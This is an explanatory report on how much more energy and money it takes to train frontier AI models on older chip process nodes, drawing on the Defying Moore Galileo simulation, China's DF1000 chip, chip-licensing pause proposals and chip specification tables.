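# The cost and energy penalty of training frontier AI models on older chip manufacturing processes

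## Process nodes, training runs and chip licensing

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Manufacturers make these AI chips, or accelerators, in successive generations of technology called process nodes, which have labels such as "14 nm", "7 nm" and "5 nm". Chips from older nodes generally do less arithmetic per watt and per dollar, so training on them takes more energy and money. This penalty affects any developer who cannot buy the newest chips. Chinese companies are currently in this position because of American export controls, and an international agreement to restrict AI computing could put others in it.

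Few companies can make the newest chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Huawei, a Chinese designer, uses a separate manufacturing chain because export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

### Process nodes and lithography

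A chip is a piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors, tiny switches that let current through or block it. A process node is the method for making them, including the shape of the transistor, the materials, the spacing of the wires above it and the machines that print the pattern. Each new node fits more transistors into a square millimetre.

Smaller transistors also switch faster and use less energy per switch. A transistor's gate, the electrode that turns it on and off, behaves like a small capacitor, as does the wire to the next transistor, and switching requires charging both. This draws about C × V² of energy from the power supply, where C is the capacitance and V is the supply voltage. Smaller gates and shorter wires have less capacitance, so they need less charge and charge faster. If a new node cuts capacitance by 30% and lowers the supply voltage from 1.0 to 0.9 volts,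 energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.81, or 57% of what it was. Because the formula squares voltage, lowering it saves more energy than lowering capacitance by the same percentage. But voltage has fallen slowly since the mid-2000s, because at very low voltages transistors no longer shut off fully and leak current while idle.

An AI chip's efficiency depends on its design as well as its transistors. In a 2020 report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed parallel calculation, less precise numbers and faster memory access among the design features that make AI chips efficient. It found AI chips to be tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient at AI work than general-purpose processors, and estimated that a thousandfold gain equals 26 years of improvement from shrinking transistors. A comparison between an old accelerator and a new one therefore reflects changes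 in both node and design, and the node may account for the smaller share of the difference.

Node names no longer refer to any particular feature of a chip. The number was once roughly the length of the transistor's gate, but the two diverged from the 1990s onward. On TSMC's 7 nm process, neighbouring gates are more than 50 nm apart and the tightest wires about 40 nm apart. Companies choose the names themselves. In 2021 Intel renamed one version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7" without shrinking anything. Nvidia's H100, the 2022 chip commonly used as a yardstick for AI computing, is made on a process called "4N" that belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family. Dividing one node name by another therefore gives no useful estimate of anything. The meaning of "leading edge", the most advanced process in volume production for AI chips, also changes over time. It meant 7 nm when CSET wrote in 2020, and 7 nm now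 counts as old.

In practice, older and newer nodes differ most in how the chips are printed. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. At 7 nm and below, a DUV machine cannot print the densest layers in a single exposure, so the factory splits each of these layers into several patterns and exposes them in turn. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and the United States and its allies restrict their export. A manufacturer without them can still reach 7 nm and, with more difficulty, go somewhat beyond it, but it gets fewer working chips from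 the same factory.

Memory is a separate bottleneck, because even a good processor sits idle much of the time if its memory is slow. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI calls it the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it.

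### Training compute and number formats

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these that a chip does per second, and its peak FLOP/s is the most it could do if it never paused. The size of a training run is then

```
training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time
```

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware failures force the run to restart from a saved copy. The formula also shows that, in principle, a developer with weaker chips can make up for their lower peak by using more of them or training for longer, as long as utilisation does not fall too far. People often state the chips' total peak in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have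 the same peak FLOP/s.

A chip's peak performance figure means little unless the number format is given. FP16 stores each number in 16 binary digits, or bits, while FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. An FP16 number can take about 65,000 different values and an FP4 number at most 16, so the shorter formats are much less precise. They also need fewer transistors and less data movement. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's throughput. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 over the past decade, and Epoch AI expects little or no room to go lower.

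Careless comparisons mix number formats, usually by accident, which can overstate the benefit of a newer process. In round numbers, the H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and 2,000 trillion in FP8. Its 7 nm predecessor, the A100, performs roughly 300 trillion in FP16 and has no FP8 circuits. The H100 is therefore about 3.3 times as fast when both chips use FP16, but about 6.7 times as fast if its FP8 figure is compared with the A100's FP16 figure. The larger ratio is fair for a developer who can train in FP8, but it doesn't measure the improvement in transistors, because a designer can put FP8 circuits on a 7 nm chip too.

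### Energy and cost penalties

Two more formulas turn a training run into electricity and money:

```
energy     = power × time
total cost = amortised hardware + energy + staff and other costs
```

A chip draws less power than the rack it sits in, and the rack draws less than the whole data centre with its cooling. Performance per watt (FLOP/s divided by power) therefore depends on which of these is measured, as well as on the number format. Amortised hardware cost is the part of the machines' price charged to one training run. If a company writes its chips off over 1,000 days and a run occupies them for 100, a tenth of their price is charged to that run.

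The energy penalty is the energy a run uses on the older-node system divided by the energy the same run uses on the leading-edge system. The cost penalty is the same ratio for total cost in dollars. The two ratios can differ widely. Suppose a developer wants to do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, at 40% utilisation, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and chips written off over 1,000 days. The older chip draws as much power as the new one and has a quarter of its peak FLOP/s, but it sells at a discount.

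| | Leading-edge chips | Older-node chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s per chip (FP16) | 1,000 trillion | 250 trillion |
| Chips needed | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Price per chip, with its share of servers and network | $40,000 | $11,000 |
| Power, whole data centre | 15 MW | 60 MW |
| Energy for the run | 36 GWh | 144 GWh |
| Amortised hardware | $40.0 million | $44.0 million |
| Electricity | $3.6 million | $14.4 million |
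| Staff and other costs | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Total | $63.6 million | $78.4 million |

The energy penalty is 4, but the cost penalty is only 1.23. Electricity was less than 6% of the leading-edge bill, so quadrupling it raises the total only modestly. The price of the chips matters far more. If the older chip had also cost $40,000, the total would have been $194.4 million and the cost penalty about 3.1. If the larger cluster achieved 30% utilisation while the smaller one achieved 40%, the run would take 133 days, the energy penalty would rise to 5.3 and the cost penalty to about 1.5, even with staff costs unchanged.

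This result depends mostly on the assumed discount for older chips. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar and computation per watt have improved at about the same rate from one generation of chips to the next, so a buyer who paid the original price for an old chip would face about the same penalty in dollars as in watts. In 2020, CSET put the overall cost of using older AI chips at ten or more times that of using the newest, citing their electricity use. At the table's prices, electricity alone could make the older system ten times as expensive only if it used about 160 times as much energy. Measurements are needed to determine whether real chips match the table.

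### Chips that need permission to run

Most writing about older nodes concerns export controls, but a proposal for slowing AI worldwide raises the same question. *d/acc* (2025), an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, briefly proposes that manufacturers build a small trusted chip into new industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not name a device, so the same three would unlock every machine in the world and nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company or army. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, but would back the scheme only if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak. He calls it a stopgap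 because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

Engineers have worked out parts of the mechanism. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed a security module that blocks a data-centre chip unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing its licence, and estimated that making it secure enough would take 18 months to four years. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), each licence is a small signed file that grants one particular chip a number of clock cycles, after which the chip halts. A regulator could use such licences to stop one owner's chips but not another's, which Buterin's shared signatures rule out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) repeats the licence check in thousands of small blocks across the chip, so that there is no single check to bypass.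 The most similar political proposal is Plan A, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that, Semafor reported, wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. Under Plan A, either country could eventually halt the chips in data centres, though *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, acknowledges that the technology may not be ready in time and that cruder kill switches might be needed instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara and colleagues, 2025) treats how several parties should issue licences together as an open research question.

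### Who would be outside

A licensing regime of this kind covers only chips that contain the lock, so anyone who holds earlier chips can operate outside it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the number of unlocked chips grows with every month of delay, and they favour methods that could work on chips already in use. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers up to late 2025, with the capacity added each quarter doubling about every nine months. If that growth held and every new chip carried a lock from a given date, unlocked chips would make up only a tenth of the world's total capacity after about 30 months. Until then, shutting down every locked chip would cut capacity by less than 90%, the lower end of Buterin's target.

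Governments could try to find the old chips instead. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues for a rival plan, the "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train models and make chips that can only run approved ones. Krueger says governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. Even the remaining 0.1% of 20 million would be 20,000 chips, twice as many as in the leading-edge cluster in the example above. *The Closing Window* (2026), however, rates tracking chips already sold as considerably harder than tracking new production. Smuggling also suggests that sold chips are hard to track. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in the country. But China opposes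 the controls that those smugglers evaded, and a Chinese government that had signed an agreement could help to find the chips.

Countries that make their own chips are the other outside actors. CNAS argued that only a few governments would need to coordinate, because a small number of allied countries hold the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. That argument applies to little beyond the leading edge. Huawei's chips, which come from outside that supply chain, made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's count. A pause that stopped every chip except Huawei's would still fall within Buterin's 90 to 99%, but the remaining chips would be in one country, which could keep adding more while other countries could not. Without EUV machines, that country would be building on older nodes, and its progress would depend on the size of the penalty.

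## What smaller transistors and better design each contribute

A country denied EUV machines can still design better 7 nm chips. Its prospects for training frontier models therefore depend on how much of each new chip's advantage comes from better design rather than smaller transistors.

*Defying Moore*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, tries to separate the contributions of smaller transistors and better design using calculations and simulation. It first keeps the design fixed and estimates how much faster a chip would run on newer nodes. It then simulates a chip designed specifically for AI on 12 nm, TSMC's refinement of its 16 nm process, and concludes that such a chip can match or slightly beat the 5 nm H100. The estimate of the transistors' contribution holds up fairly well for the step from 7 nm to 3 nm, but the case for the 12 nm chip is much weaker.

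### How much a newer node improves a transistor

The authors start from the estimates below, all relative to 12 nm.

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a given circuit | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

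Delay is the time a signal takes to get through a transistor, so a chip with half the delay can run its clock twice as fast. Much of the improvement comes in the earlier steps. From 12 nm to 7 nm, a circuit shrinks by 60%, draws 39% less power and costs 38% less per transistor. From 5 nm to 3 nm, it shrinks by about a third, but its power does not change and its cost per transistor falls by only 4%. A manufacturer that reaches 7 nm without EUV machines therefore already has much of the improvement in the table, though going on to 3 nm would cut a circuit's power by another 30% and its cost per transistor by another 19%.

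The newer columns are less certain than the older ones. The table cites two works, from 2017 and 2019, and the 2017 one covers nodes only down to 7 nm, so the 3 nm values are presumably projections. The rows are also slightly inconsistent. A 3 nm wafer costs 2.62 times as much and a circuit takes up 0.14 times the area, which should make a transistor cost 0.37 times as much, but the table gives 0.50. One possible reason is that some parts of a chip have stopped shrinking. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that new nodes no longer increase the density of SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor. AI chips contain a lot of SRAM, so a whole chip shrinks less than its arithmetic circuits do.

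### From faster transistors to faster training

A chip with seven times as many transistors doesn't train a model seven times as fast, because arithmetic is only part of the work. The operations in a training run can be sorted into three kinds. Compute-bound operations, mostly multiplications of large matrices, are limited by the speed of the arithmetic circuits. Memory-bound operations, such as adding or rescaling long lists of numbers, do little arithmetic on each number and are limited by how fast the HBM delivers the data. Latency-bound operations are small or scattered, and the chip spends most of the time waiting for individual items to arrive.

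The paper measured the mix on the V100, Nvidia's 12 nm chip from 2017, using MLPerf, a standard set of machine-learning benchmarks. BERT, an early language model and the closest in the set to a modern chatbot, spent 72% of its time on compute-bound operations, 25% on memory-bound ones and 3% on latency-bound ones. DLRM, a recommendation system, spent 65% of its time on latency-bound operations.

The speedup from a newer node is then

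```
speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)
```

Here r_bw, r_c and r_l are the fractions of the old chip's running time that are memory-bound, compute-bound and latency-bound, which add up to 1. The s values are how many times faster the new chip runs each part. This is a version of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes.

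For the move from 12 nm to 3 nm, the authors set the values as follows:

- s_bw = 1. HBM sits in separate chips, and a 12 nm processor can connect to the same HBM as a 3 nm one, so they give the newer node no credit for memory.
- s_c = 14.5. On a chip of the same size, 3 nm allows 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits, each running 2.165 times as fast. (The table's rounded values would give slightly more.)
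- s_l is about 2.6. Extra area for on-chip memory shortens the waiting, but with diminishing returns, so this uses the square root of 6.7. The authors also tried other exponents, from 0.25 to 1, and the result changed little.

They represent large language models with r_c = 0.64 and r_l = 0.10, which leaves r_bw = 0.26:

```
time on 12 nm chip = 0.26 + 0.64 + 0.10            = 1.00
time on 3 nm chip  = 0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6
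                   = 0.260 + 0.044 + 0.039          = 0.343
speedup            = 1 / 0.343                      = 2.9
```

Arithmetic took most of the time on the old chip. It takes an eighth as long on the new one, which spends three-quarters of its time waiting for memory. The same calculation gives a speedup over 12 nm of 2.0 for 7 nm and 2.6 for 5 nm. Dividing the 3 nm speedup of 2.9 by the 7 nm speedup of 2.0 gives 1.45 for the step from 7 nm to 3 nm. With r_c = 0.50, which the authors consider typical of the whole benchmark set, the speedups to 3 nm fall to 2.1 from 12 nm and 1.3 from 7 nm. The traditional expectation of a doubling with each of three node generations would have given 8 from 12 nm. If the authors are right, a developer limited to 7 nm would need about one and a half times as many chips as one with 3 nm chips of the same size and design.

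The formula predicted that BERT would run 2.3 times as fast on the 7 nm A100 as on the V100, and timing both chips showed a speedup of 2.1. For a medical imaging model, the predicted and measured speedups were both 2.1. The largest error was for DLRM, with 1.8 predicted and 1.2 measured. The formula never underestimated the A100's speedup across the six applications tested. It also overestimated the speedup for most of the individual operations timed, though only slightly for the memory-bound ones. One reason may be the sorting rule, which counts an operation as compute-bound if it keeps just over a fifth of the chip's matrix circuits busy.

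This check tests only the formula, not the scaling table, because it uses the A100's actual compute and memory bandwidth. From 12 nm to 7 nm, the table implies 3.4 times the compute on a chip of the same size (2.5 times the circuits at 1.35 times the speed). The A100's peak compute was about 2.6 times that of its 12 nm predecessor, or about three-quarters of what the table implies, even though Nvidia could also change the design.

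### Memory and power limits

Holding memory bandwidth fixed caps the speedup at 1/0.26, or about 3.8, even if arithmetic and waiting took no time. In practice, memory bandwidth also changes between chip generations. In the paper's measurements, memory-bound operations ran 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast on the A100 as on the V100. If a 3 nm chip had twice the bandwidth of the 12 nm chip, the formula would give a speedup of 4.7.

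That larger figure is close to what a buyer would see when comparing two products, but it does not isolate the transistors' contribution. A designer could put the faster memory on the 12 nm chip too, if a supplier would sell it. If both chips get twice the bandwidth, the 12 nm chip's time falls to 0.87 and the 3 nm chip's to 0.213, making the 3 nm chip 4.1 times as fast, compared with the published 2.9. Faster memory leaves both chips spending more of their time on arithmetic, where the 3 nm chip has its largest advantage. The speedup from 7 nm to 3 nm also rises, from 1.45 to 1.8. The transistors' contribution therefore depends on how fast the memory is.

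The value of 0.64 for r_c is also odd. The formula needs fractions measured on the older chip, but according to the paper, this one was computed for BERT on a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100. Using the paper's fractions measured on the V100 raises the result only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2. But if 0.64 does describe the newer chip, applying the formula in reverse would give a speedup of nearly 10.

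Power is a more serious problem. The table has a power row, but the paper never applies it to the 14.5-fold rise in compute. The paper says it holds clock frequency fixed, yet the 14.5 figure includes a 2.165-fold increase in clock speed, which the paper describes as an increase at constant power.

The row can be read in two ways. If 0.43 is the power of a 3 nm circuit at the old clock speed, 6.7 times as many circuits draw 2.9 times as much power, and raising the clock brings that to 6.2 times. A 350-watt chip would then become a 2,200-watt chip, and at a fixed 350 watts, compute would rise by 2.3 times. If 0.43 already allows for the faster clock, the chip would draw 2.9 times as much power, or 1,000 watts, and compute at a fixed 350 watts would rise by 5.0 times. Both increases in compute are far below 14.5 times.

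Nvidia's choices suggest that designers rarely use the extra clock speed that smaller transistors allow. The article lists a 1.4 GHz clock for both the A100 and the H100, although according to its scaling table, 5 nm transistors could switch about 45% faster than 7 nm ones.

The next table shows the speedup recalculated under these assumptions. Where a cell has two numbers, the lower one comes from the stricter reading of the power row.

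| Assumption | 12 nm to 3 nm | 7 nm to 3 nm |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.9 | 1.45 |
| Same power for every chip | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Twice the memory bandwidth for every chip | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Same power and twice the bandwidth | 2.0 to 2.9 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

The rows with equal power are the most useful for estimating the energy penalty. If two chips draw the same power, the energy each uses is proportional to the time it takes, so the speedup equals the energy penalty. On these figures, a developer would use 20 to 60% more energy with 7 nm transistors than with 3 nm transistors, and 1.7 to 2.9 times as much with 12 nm transistors.

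These ranges may be too low. A designer with spare transistors can run more circuits at a slower clock and a lower voltage, which saves energy on each operation. The paper acknowledges that adjusting voltage and frequency could change its results. The calculation also assumes that a chip draws full power while it waits for memory.

### A 12 nm chip designed for AI

Galileo is a simulated chip used to estimate what design can contribute. A graphics processor such as the A100 devotes a lot of silicon to things that AI training doesn't need, including circuits for very precise 64-bit arithmetic and large stores of intermediate values for thousands of simultaneous threads. It also has to process many examples at once to keep its circuits busy, which pushes more data through its main memory. Galileo instead has a grid of simple cores, 2,048 in the smaller version. Each core has a unit that multiplies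 many numbers at a time and a small controller that sends data directly to the cores that will need it next. Galileo rereads its main memory less often, so it needs less memory bandwidth.

The two simulated versions, G7 and G5, are both 12 nm designs, named after the 7 nm and 5 nm chips they were meant to rival. The H100 in the comparison is the 350-watt plug-in card, which has about three-quarters of the full-power version's peak performance.

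| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak FP16 (trillion FLOP/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Rated power (watts) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Clock (GHz) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| HBM (gigabytes) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Energy per operation (picojoules) | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

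In simulation, the G7 trained the benchmark models 2.2 times as fast as the A100 on average and ran finished models 2.5 times as fast. Its estimated power efficiency was 6 times the A100's for training and 7 times for running models. The G5 was only 1.1 times as fast as the H100 for training and 1.4 times as fast for running models, with 3.0 and 3.8 times the power efficiency. The H100's peak compute would not fit on one 12 nm die, because a lithography machine can expose only about 830 mm² at once. The G5's peak was therefore limited to 78% of the H100's, and at that level better design could barely make up for the larger transistors.

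The G7 and the A100 have almost the same peak FLOP/s, so the whole speedup comes from higher utilisation. Since no chip can exceed its peak, the A100 must have averaged less than half of its peak FLOP/s in the training tests. A developer whose software already achieves higher utilisation than that on an A100 has less to gain from Galileo.

The efficiency figures are hard to reconcile with the power ratings. A chip that is 2.2 times as fast and rated at 200 watts instead of 250 is 2.75 times as efficient per rated watt, not 6 times. The G5 has the same rating as the H100, so on this basis its advantage for training is 1.1 times, not 3.0. The larger figures appear to come from the modelled energy per operation, and they could be right only if Galileo ran far below its rated power. A simulation can easily produce that result, but confirming it would require building the chip.

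The G5 also did worse than the H100 at training BERT, the only language model in the set and the most relevant to frontier training. The H100 can do parts of the calculation in FP8, which lets it train BERT 6.7 times as fast as the A100. According to the paper, a designer could add FP8 to the G5 as well, but the simulations didn't include this, and the extra circuits would take space from others on a die that is already as large as a lithography machine allows.

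The Galileo study simulated one chip and left out the network that a training cluster needs, although work it cites suggests that perfect communication between chips would improve performance by 10 to 40%. The G5's small memory makes the network more important because data must move among more chips. A trillion-parameter model stored in FP16 takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which fills 25 H100s or 63 G5s before the training run has stored anything else. Part of the comparison is also indirect. The study could not run Nvidia's BERT training code on a single A100, so it estimated that result from other measurements, and it took the H100's speeds from Nvidia's published results. It also describes software as a significant hurdle for any new design.

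Even so, their general point about design is sound. Taking a chip from a description of its circuits to a working product takes about 18 months, according to the article, and needs no EUV machine. The simulation makes it plausible that a specialised 12 nm chip could beat a 7 nm GPU on some work, but it doesn't establish that one could match an H100 at training large language models.

### China's 14 nm chip with stacked memory

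According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, Wei Shaojun told an industry summit in November 2025 that Chinese factories could combine 14 nm processors with 18 nm memory and get performance comparable to Nvidia's 4 nm chips. Wei, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs the chip-design branch of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said a supercomputing centre built this way would use 85% less energy than one with a traditional architecture and cost 57% as much.

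The idea depends on hybrid bonding. The manufacturer places memory directly on top of the processor, instead of beside it as with HBM, and fuses their copper contacts together without solder. The contacts can then sit less than 10 micrometres apart, so many more of them fit. Data travels a shorter distance through more connections, which increases bandwidth and reduces the energy used to move each bit. The memory can be ordinary DRAM, the kind used in all sorts of computers, so a Chinese manufacturer would not need imported HBM.

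According to *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* (2025), by the market research firm TrendForce, Wei cited 120 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 2 trillion FLOP/s per watt and said that these surpassed Nvidia's A100. TrendForce noted that the A100 reaches 312 trillion FLOP/s. A report on the hardware site 3DTested added that Wei had not given the number format and that there was no evidence that such a chip existed or that China could build one.

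How the proposed chip's claimed efficiency compares with that of the A100 and H100 depends on the unstated number format. In FP16, the A100 card delivers about 1.25 trillion FLOP/s per watt and the H100 card about 2.2 trillion, based on the peaks and power ratings listed above. If Wei meant FP16, the proposed chip would have come close to the H100 per watt, though it would take six of them to match the speed of one H100 card. If Wei meant an 8-bit format, the chip would have been less efficient than the A100, a 7 nm product from 2020 that delivers 2.5 trillion operations per second per watt in that format.

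Wei's own company has since built a chip of this kind. Dongfang Suanxin is a Shanghai start-up founded in May 2024, and its investors include state funds. China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) identifies Wei as the company's chairman and chief executive. Wei was therefore promoting a technology that the start-up hoped to sell.

In July 2026 the company unveiled the DF1000, a 14 nm processor with memory stacked on top. *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Wency Chen, 2026) reported a peak of 520 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, and memory bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes per second. The company said the chip was ready for mass production and would begin shipping by the end of 2026. Neither Chen nor TrendForce gives its power draw, so the claims about energy remain untested. At 2 trillion FLOP/s per watt, the chip would draw 260 watts at that peak.

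The DF1000 is slower than the chips that Wei said 14 nm could rival. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) cites a comparison that gives it 52.6% of the full-power H100's peak performance and nearly twice its memory bandwidth. Eastmoney's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026), on the chip's appearance at an AI conference in Shanghai, nonetheless has a headline that translates as "14 nm process, 4 nm performance".

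The speedup formula gives a rough estimate of how much the extra bandwidth helps. Suppose a job's time on the H100 is 64% compute-bound, 26% memory-bound and 10% latency-bound, and that the latency-bound part takes equally long on both chips. The DF1000 would take about 1.45 times as long, making it 69% as fast as the H100, compared with the 53% that its peak FLOP/s alone would suggest. If nothing were latency-bound, the two chips would tie on a job that was compute-bound for only about 35% of its time on the H100. Language model training is more compute-bound than that, according to the measurements in *Defying Moore*.

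The 12 nm V100 had a peak of about 120 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. The DF1000's peak is more than four times as high, even though its transistors are a slightly older generation. Some of the gain may come from putting more silicon into one package, but most of the rest has to come from design. The DF1000's peak is also close to the 590 trillion FLOP/s that was possible on one 12 nm die in the Galileo simulation, which makes both figures more believable.

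Dongfang Suanxin plans to double the DF1000's performance with the DF2000, which TrendForce says is due in the last quarter of 2026, and to double it again in late 2027. But China Daily quoted Wei as expecting only that the next design would be ready for the factory by the end of 2026, and working chips usually take months more. According to TrendForce, Wei also said that stacking several layers of silicon often lowers the yield, and that limited access to advanced nodes still ultimately limits performance.

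### Leading-edge designers can use the same ideas

Better design is limited as a way to catch up, because nothing in Galileo or the DF1000 works only at 12 nm or 14 nm. Under the speedup model, Galileo on a 5 nm process would be about 2.6 times as fast as the 12 nm version, and so nearly 3 times as fast as the H100. A design idea that anyone can copy speeds up chips on both older and newer nodes and leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged.

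Leading-edge companies are already working on stacking. TSMC has its own hybrid bonding technology for joining chips vertically, and Meta has presented a design with 3D-stacked memory, according to SemiAnalysis. TSMC's researchers are also trying to build DRAM into the wiring layers above a processor's transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that SK Hynix plans to use hybrid bonding in HBM5, a future generation of HBM. Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips, has announced a package that stacks processors and combines more than 6,000 mm² of silicon with up to 12 stacks of HBM, TechPowerUp reported.

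Smaller firms are also pursuing stacked memory, mostly for running models on devices, not training them. *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) describes a Taiwanese company that expects to ship memory bonded directly to processors in 2027. *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a similar Chinese product, though the claim of mass production comes from the company.

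Supporters of older nodes can reply that design ideas help older nodes more, because newer nodes do little for memory-bound work. Monica Chen (2026) reports in *Breaking AI's memory wall* that memory bandwidth is growing more slowly than processor performance and has become a major constraint on AI chips. If the trend continues, leading-edge chips will spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. In the speedup model, a job that is 70% memory-bound, 20% compute-bound and 10% latency-bound runs only 1.3 times as fast at 3 nm as at 12 nm. On-chip memory has also stopped shrinking, which reduces the advantage of the newest nodes.

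The reply is correct about today's chips, but it gets weaker as stacked memory improves. The DF1000 has more than three times as much memory bandwidth per FLOP/s as the H100, so it should seldom have to wait for data. Its speed will depend mainly on its arithmetic circuits, which benefit most from newer transistors. If memory never limited the chips being compared, the speedup model's gap between 12 nm and 3 nm would be a factor of about 9 at unlimited power and 2.4 to 4.5 at equal power. Between 7 nm and 3 nm, it would be 3 at unlimited power and 1.4 to 2.1 at equal power. Stacked memory would therefore help an older-node manufacturer most while its rivals lacked it. Once everyone had it, transistors would matter more than they do now.

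That advantage could last longer under a licensing regime. If an agreement stopped companies from making or running better licensed chips, an outside actor could keep improving its designs while the licensed chips stayed the same. The gap would then narrow with each new design until the designs reached the ceiling that Wei described.

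## Specifications and prices of chips sold since 2017

The speedup model isolates the effect of transistors by holding everything else fixed. In practice, each new accelerator brings a new design, faster memory and a new price along with any change of node. Figures for chips sold therefore show the whole gap between older and newer chips. A few pairs of chips differ in only some of these respects, and comparing them helps to separate the causes of the gap.

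### Seven chips from 16 nm to 3 nm

Nvidia sells many of its chips both as plug-in cards, which fit ordinary servers, and as modules, which sit on special boards and can draw more power. The table below takes its V100 figures from Nvidia (2019), its H100 module figures from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), and its B200 and Rubin figures from Nvidia's specifications. Its A100 and H100 card ratings come from *Defying Moore*. Epoch AI lists the peak performance of TPUs, the accelerators that Google designs for its own data centres.

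| Chip | Year | Node | FP16 (trillion FLOP/s) | Power (W) | FP16 per watt (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 card | 2017 | 12 nm | 112 | 250 | 0.45 | 0.9 | – |
| V100 module | 2017 | 12 nm | 125 | 300 | 0.42 | 0.9 | – |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 16 nm | 120 | – | – | – | not sold |
| A100 card | 2020 | 7 nm | 312 | 250 | 1.25 | – | about $12,000 |
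| TPU v4 | 2021 | 7 nm | 280 | – | – | – | not sold |
| H100 card | 2022 | 5 nm family | 756 | 350 | 2.16 | – | – |
| H100 module | 2022 | 5 nm family | 990 | 700 | 1.41 | 3.4 | $30,000 in 2023, $26,000 in 2025 |
| B200 | 2024 | 5 nm family | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 7.8 | about $37,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 4,000 | 2,300 | 1.74 | 19.2 | – |

Nvidia's B200 datasheet gives totals for eight chips using sparsity, a technique that skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Most training can't use sparsity, so the table shows one-sixteenth of the datasheet's figure. The power figure for Rubin comes from Tom's Hardware, which reported that Nvidia had raised the chip's limit by 500 watts to 2,300. The A100 and B200 prices are calculated from Epoch AI's H100 prices and its figures for other chips' performance per dollar relative to the H100. The B200 price is for the slightly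 faster version in Nvidia's GB200 systems.

The next table compares each chip with Rubin, the newest. The last column assumes that developers train in FP8 on chips with FP8 circuits and in FP16 on the others.

| Chip | Chips needed to match one Rubin (FP16) | Energy per operation, Rubin = 1 (FP16) | Energy per operation, Rubin = 1 (FP8 if available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 module | 32 | 4.2 | 18 |
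| TPU v3 | 33 | – | – |
| A100 card | 13 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| TPU v4 | 14 | – | – |
| H100 card | 5.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| H100 module | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| B200 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

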